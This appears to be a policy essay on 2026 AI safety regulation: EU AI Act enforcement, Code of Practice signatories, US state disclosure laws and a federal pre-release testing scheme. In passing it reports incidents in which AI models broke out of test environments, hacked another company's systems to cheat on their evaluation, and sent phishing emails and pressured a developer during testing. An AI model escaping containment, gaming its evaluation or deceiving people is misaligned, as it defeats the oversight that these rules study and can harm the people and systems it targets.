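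The suit is about the pace of development, not the sharing of evaluation tools. An agreement to slow down would limit what companies offer customers, whereas a shared test can help companies release a safe product sooner. The subscribers will also have to show that there was an agreement, because under American law, similar opinions expressed in public by several executives are not enough.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. Altman's argument is stronger for evaluation tools, since Anthropic had released Petri and Bloom without a waiver. Amodei's request makes more sense for talks about when to train or release more powerful models, where the legal risk is much greater.

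In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Such guidance could state that exchanging test methods and warnings is lawful, without permitting companies to coordinate their releases.

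## Enforcement in Europe and disclosure laws in the United States, 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the AI Office could not fine providers that ignored them until 2 August 2026. In the United States, California began requiring large developers to publish some of their safety results in January 2026, and New York and Illinois have laws that take effect in 2027. The federal government has a voluntary scheme for seeing models before release.

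### Signatories and everyone else

The European Commission lists 21 signatories. Seven are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 14 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Many of these 14 probably don't train models large enough for the Safety and Security chapter to matter to them. xAI has signed only that chapter.

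Meta is the most prominent American company that has not signed the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Providers had made the same objection to the duty to share tools. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have not signed either.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies that don't rely on the Code to show compliance do a gap analysis, comparing their own measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. So Meta doesn't have to write a Model Report, but it may have to supply much of the same evidence when the AI Office asks. Signing can also help a company that faces a fine, since Article 101 requires the Commission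 to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

### The powers that began in August 2026

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. In the invented cyberattack test, the AI Office could ask for further information such as all 400 transcripts, the scoring program, or an explanation of why the testers stopped at ten attempts per network. It would have to state the purpose of the request and set a deadline.

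Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It may do this when the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules on access, the choice of experts and confidential information. These rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the power to evaluate models.

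Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined 7.5% of it. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion. Refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer is enough for a fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A provider that tested its model thoroughly could therefore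 still be fined for concealing the results.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where those talks are not sufficient. This probably gets information out of cooperative companies faster. It also means that outsiders can't use the number of formal requests to judge how much the AI Office has learned.

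### The first requests for information

Published accounts differ on the date of the first formal requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates them to 24 August 2026, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*, a London law firm's monthly summary. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary from 虎嗅网, gives 29 August, and *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from TIC's en la Web, gives 1 September.

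The evidence favours 24 August. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. This rules out the two later dates, when officials seem only to have confirmed the requests publicly.

It is less clear which companies received which questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv reports more precisely that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and the safety questions to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Virkkunen did not name these developers.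 She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close contact with some for months.

The Commission asked how much access developers give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, how they monitor models after release, and how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. Wright also reports questions about how companies test for cybersecurity risks and what they do when a model breaks out of its test environment. None of these accounts mentions a question about sharing tools with other developers.

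The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The phrase probably comes from EU competition procedure, in which the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but can fine it for not answering only after a formal decision. Article 101 of the AI Act does not make this distinction, but Euractiv describes a similar process, in which the Commission sends a second request before it considers a fine.

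Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that in July OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic's models had also gained access to outside systems. By 12 October the Commission was pressing both companies for more answers, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the follow-up questions: how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

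These incidents exposed a possible gap in the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. According to the Chinese commentary, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a developer could argue that it need not tell the AI Office anything about a model it never releases.

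I doubt the gap is that wide. The Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if every duty began at release. Most evaluations of a released model also take place before release, so the AI Office can hardly assess compliance without them. The argument is strongest for models that the developer abandons or keeps for internal use, whose test results might be the most alarming.

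### Can the AI Office check the answers?

Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. An earlier article by Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, put the number working on AI safety at 40. Both figures are less than half of the 100 that the Code's chairs had asked for a year before.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the unit has help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and from the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, the lead scientific adviser, whose work includes model testing. Employees of providers can report suspected violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. This could matter a good deal for evaluations, because an employee may be the only person able to tell the AI Office about a test the company left out.

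Running safety tests is harder than reading reports of them. Wright reports that between 25 and 28 July, AI agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it invented identities, sent phishing emails and tried to persuade a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute noticed the unusual network traffic and contained the incident within about an hour. The AI Office had far less experience with such tests and would need equally good monitoring before running a hacking test on a model of this kind.

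### Why these powers don't reach rivals

If the AI Office obtained the 40 networks and the elicitation software under Article 91, it could rerun the test and catch a developer that had tested carelessly. It could not pass the material to a competitor, because Article 78 requires the AI Office and any experts the Commission appoints to keep it confidential.

The Commission has little basis for ordering the developer to share the test itself. The Act contains no duty to share tools, so the Commission cannot request compliance with one under Article 93 or fine a company for breaching one. Article 93 also lets it request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Even then, giving a rival the test would not make the developer's own model safer, except perhaps where the danger came from the two companies' models interacting.

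Two indirect routes are more promising. A developer under investigation could offer to share a tool, and the Commission could make the offer binding if sharing the tool would help mitigate a systemic risk. The developer would have to make the offer first, but it might well prefer this to a restriction on its model.

The other route is through the Scientific Panel. One of its tasks is to contribute to tools and methods for evaluating general-purpose models, and under Article 91 it can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work from a provider. The panel could study how several companies test for hacking ability, then help build a public test that small developers could use and that reveals no company's secrets. This would take years longer than copying a company's software, and a cautious panel might produce a test much less advanced than the companies' own.

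### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the AI Act. The count includes later training, so a model first trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and then improved with another 4 × 10^25 would be covered. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

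These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in certain ways, such as through help with making weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of these risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

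California's duty to the public is firmer than the EU Code's because a developer can't decide that publication is unnecessary. Signatories to the Code publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary". A developer in California can redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

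But a summary can be short. If the developer in the cyberattack example had used the test to assess a catastrophic risk, it would have to summarise the result, but it probably wouldn't have to publish the figure "12 out of 40". The law doesn't require it to publish the networks, the scoring program or the instructions it gave the model.

Developers must give the state's Office of Emergency Services, but not the public, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries cover unreleased models that the AI Act may miss. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a European fine of 3% of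 turnover.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

The version of the act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. This resembles the reproducibility standard in the EU Code, but developers would not have had to give the records to competitors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the basis of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

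Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor would probably have to examine evaluation records to check whether a company ran the tests it promised. A good audit could expose a company that described its elicitation as thorough when it had hardly tried, but it would be less useful if the company had promised very little and done what it promised.

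The Chinese commentary notes that the Illinois law explicitly covers development, although the main disclosure duties in the American laws still begin at deployment.

California's law does not require developers to share evaluation tools or working methods with other developers, and neither do the reported duties in New York and Illinois. Small developers benefit only from what they can read in the published frameworks and summaries.

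### The federal framework

An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed US agencies to set up a process for developers to voluntarily submit models to the government up to 30 days before public release. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta met officials on 4 August to review the resulting framework. Wright reports that it covers closed models and exempts open-weight ones, although officials said they might include open-weight models once these reach the frontier.

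Under this scheme, the government receives access to a model and can run its own tests. It has kept its testing criteria private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but outside researchers can't check the tests and other developers can't learn from them. According to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), people who designed the European and British approaches thought whatever framework the United States chose would be just the start.

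*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After these events, a developer may not feel free to decline a "voluntary" test, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

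### What each recipient gets

The table covers developers of the most capable models. "Nothing" means that the rules create no duty to share with that group.

| Regime | Government | Outside evaluators or auditors | Public | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test documentation on request, incident reports, and access to the model if the Commission demands it | Access only for experts the Commission appoints | A summary of training content | Nothing |
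| EU Code, for signatories | A full Model Report, normally by release | Access to models, with exemptions | Summaries of frameworks and reports, where necessary | Nothing |
| California, from 2026 | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Nothing, but developers disclose how far they used evaluators | Frameworks and summaries of results | Nothing |
| New York, from 2027 | Incident reports | No audit requirement | Frameworks | Nothing |
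| Illinois, from 2027 | Duties similar to those in New York and California | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Duties similar to those in New York and California | Nothing |
| US federal framework | Voluntary access to closed models up to 30 days before release | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A company that operates in both Europe and the United States has to satisfy both sets of rules, and the combination may help readers more than either set alone. The EU's AI Office can see the detail behind a summary that California law requires the company to publish, and could ask the company to explain any discrepancy between the two.

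### Proposals to widen disclosure

Martino Lena wants the next revision of the Code to include her public taxonomy of testing decisions. The AI Office would own the taxonomy, which could follow the Code's stages from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Providers could still choose as they liked at each step, but would state what they had chosen and why.

Her best example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This choice is cautious, but it can change a score a lot. Suppose the customer version in the cyberattack example got the file on three networks and refused to try on 20. It would score 3 out of 40 if refusals counted as failures and 23 if they counted as successes. An entry in the taxonomy would show readers which rule the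 company had used without revealing any code.

This seems to me the easiest to carry out of the year's useful proposals. It would show small developers which decisions they had to make, though it would not give them any tools. Its weak point is enforcement, since a company could fill in each entry with something too vague to challenge.

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A resident team could see failed runs, discarded tests and arguments about when to stop, which rarely appear in written reports. But Article 92 provides for evaluations of particular models for stated reasons, and reading it as permission for a permanent team would be a stretch. The laboratories would have to agree, or the EU would have to change the law. Anthropic has committed to embedding third-party evaluators, though only days after it denied the UK's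 AI Security Institute pre-release access to Mythos 5.1. Hungary's minister Zoltán Tanács has also called for an international agreement on developing AI safely, according to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026).

Other proposals concern testing by governments. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same month, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen invited the main laboratories to talks and called for international collaboration on testing and evaluation (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). If governments tested together, they would need common tools and could publish at least the software.

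In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and the amount of computing power used in training. They also want the Commission to use all its powers to follow up its requests, including fines and removal from the market. These measures would make disclosure to the regulator more reliable but would not widen it.

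### Could a duty to share tools come back?

Under Article 56, the AI Office must, as appropriate, encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice, particularly as new standards emerge. The article would not prevent the drafters from restoring the measure they deleted in 2025, and they already have wording for it in the third draft.

They would also have a better argument than they had then. The third draft's appeal to interactions between different companies' models sounded rather theoretical in March 2025, but one company's models have since attacked another company during a test. If a rival's test environment is badly sealed, everyone connected to the internet has an interest in fixing it. Software for containing dangerous tests would be a sensible thing to share first, and it is also easier to share than a set of attacks.

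The scope objection would also return, and the companies would have more leverage than the drafters because a signatory that disliked the new duty could refuse to accept a revised Code. If the Commission wrote common rules instead, they would implement Articles 53 and 55, so they would be poorly suited to imposing an obligation that neither article contains. It would be much easier to agree on encouraging signatories to share through their taskforce.

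A European standard is more likely to create a common evaluation method than to require providers to share their own methods. A harmonised standard could specify how many attempts a hacking test needs, how to treat refusals and how to report elicitation. Providers would have a strong reason to follow it, because they would then be presumed to comply with the law. Company experts helping to write the standard would have to describe some of their practices. They would probably leave out the sensitive parts, especially since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards.

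A standard could specify a public tool, which would give Article 55's phrase "standardised protocols and tools" a concrete meaning, but it could not make a company give its private software to a rival. Legislators would have to amend the Act to create a duty that also bound Meta and the other non-signatories, and they left Article 55 unchanged when they reopened the Act in 2026.
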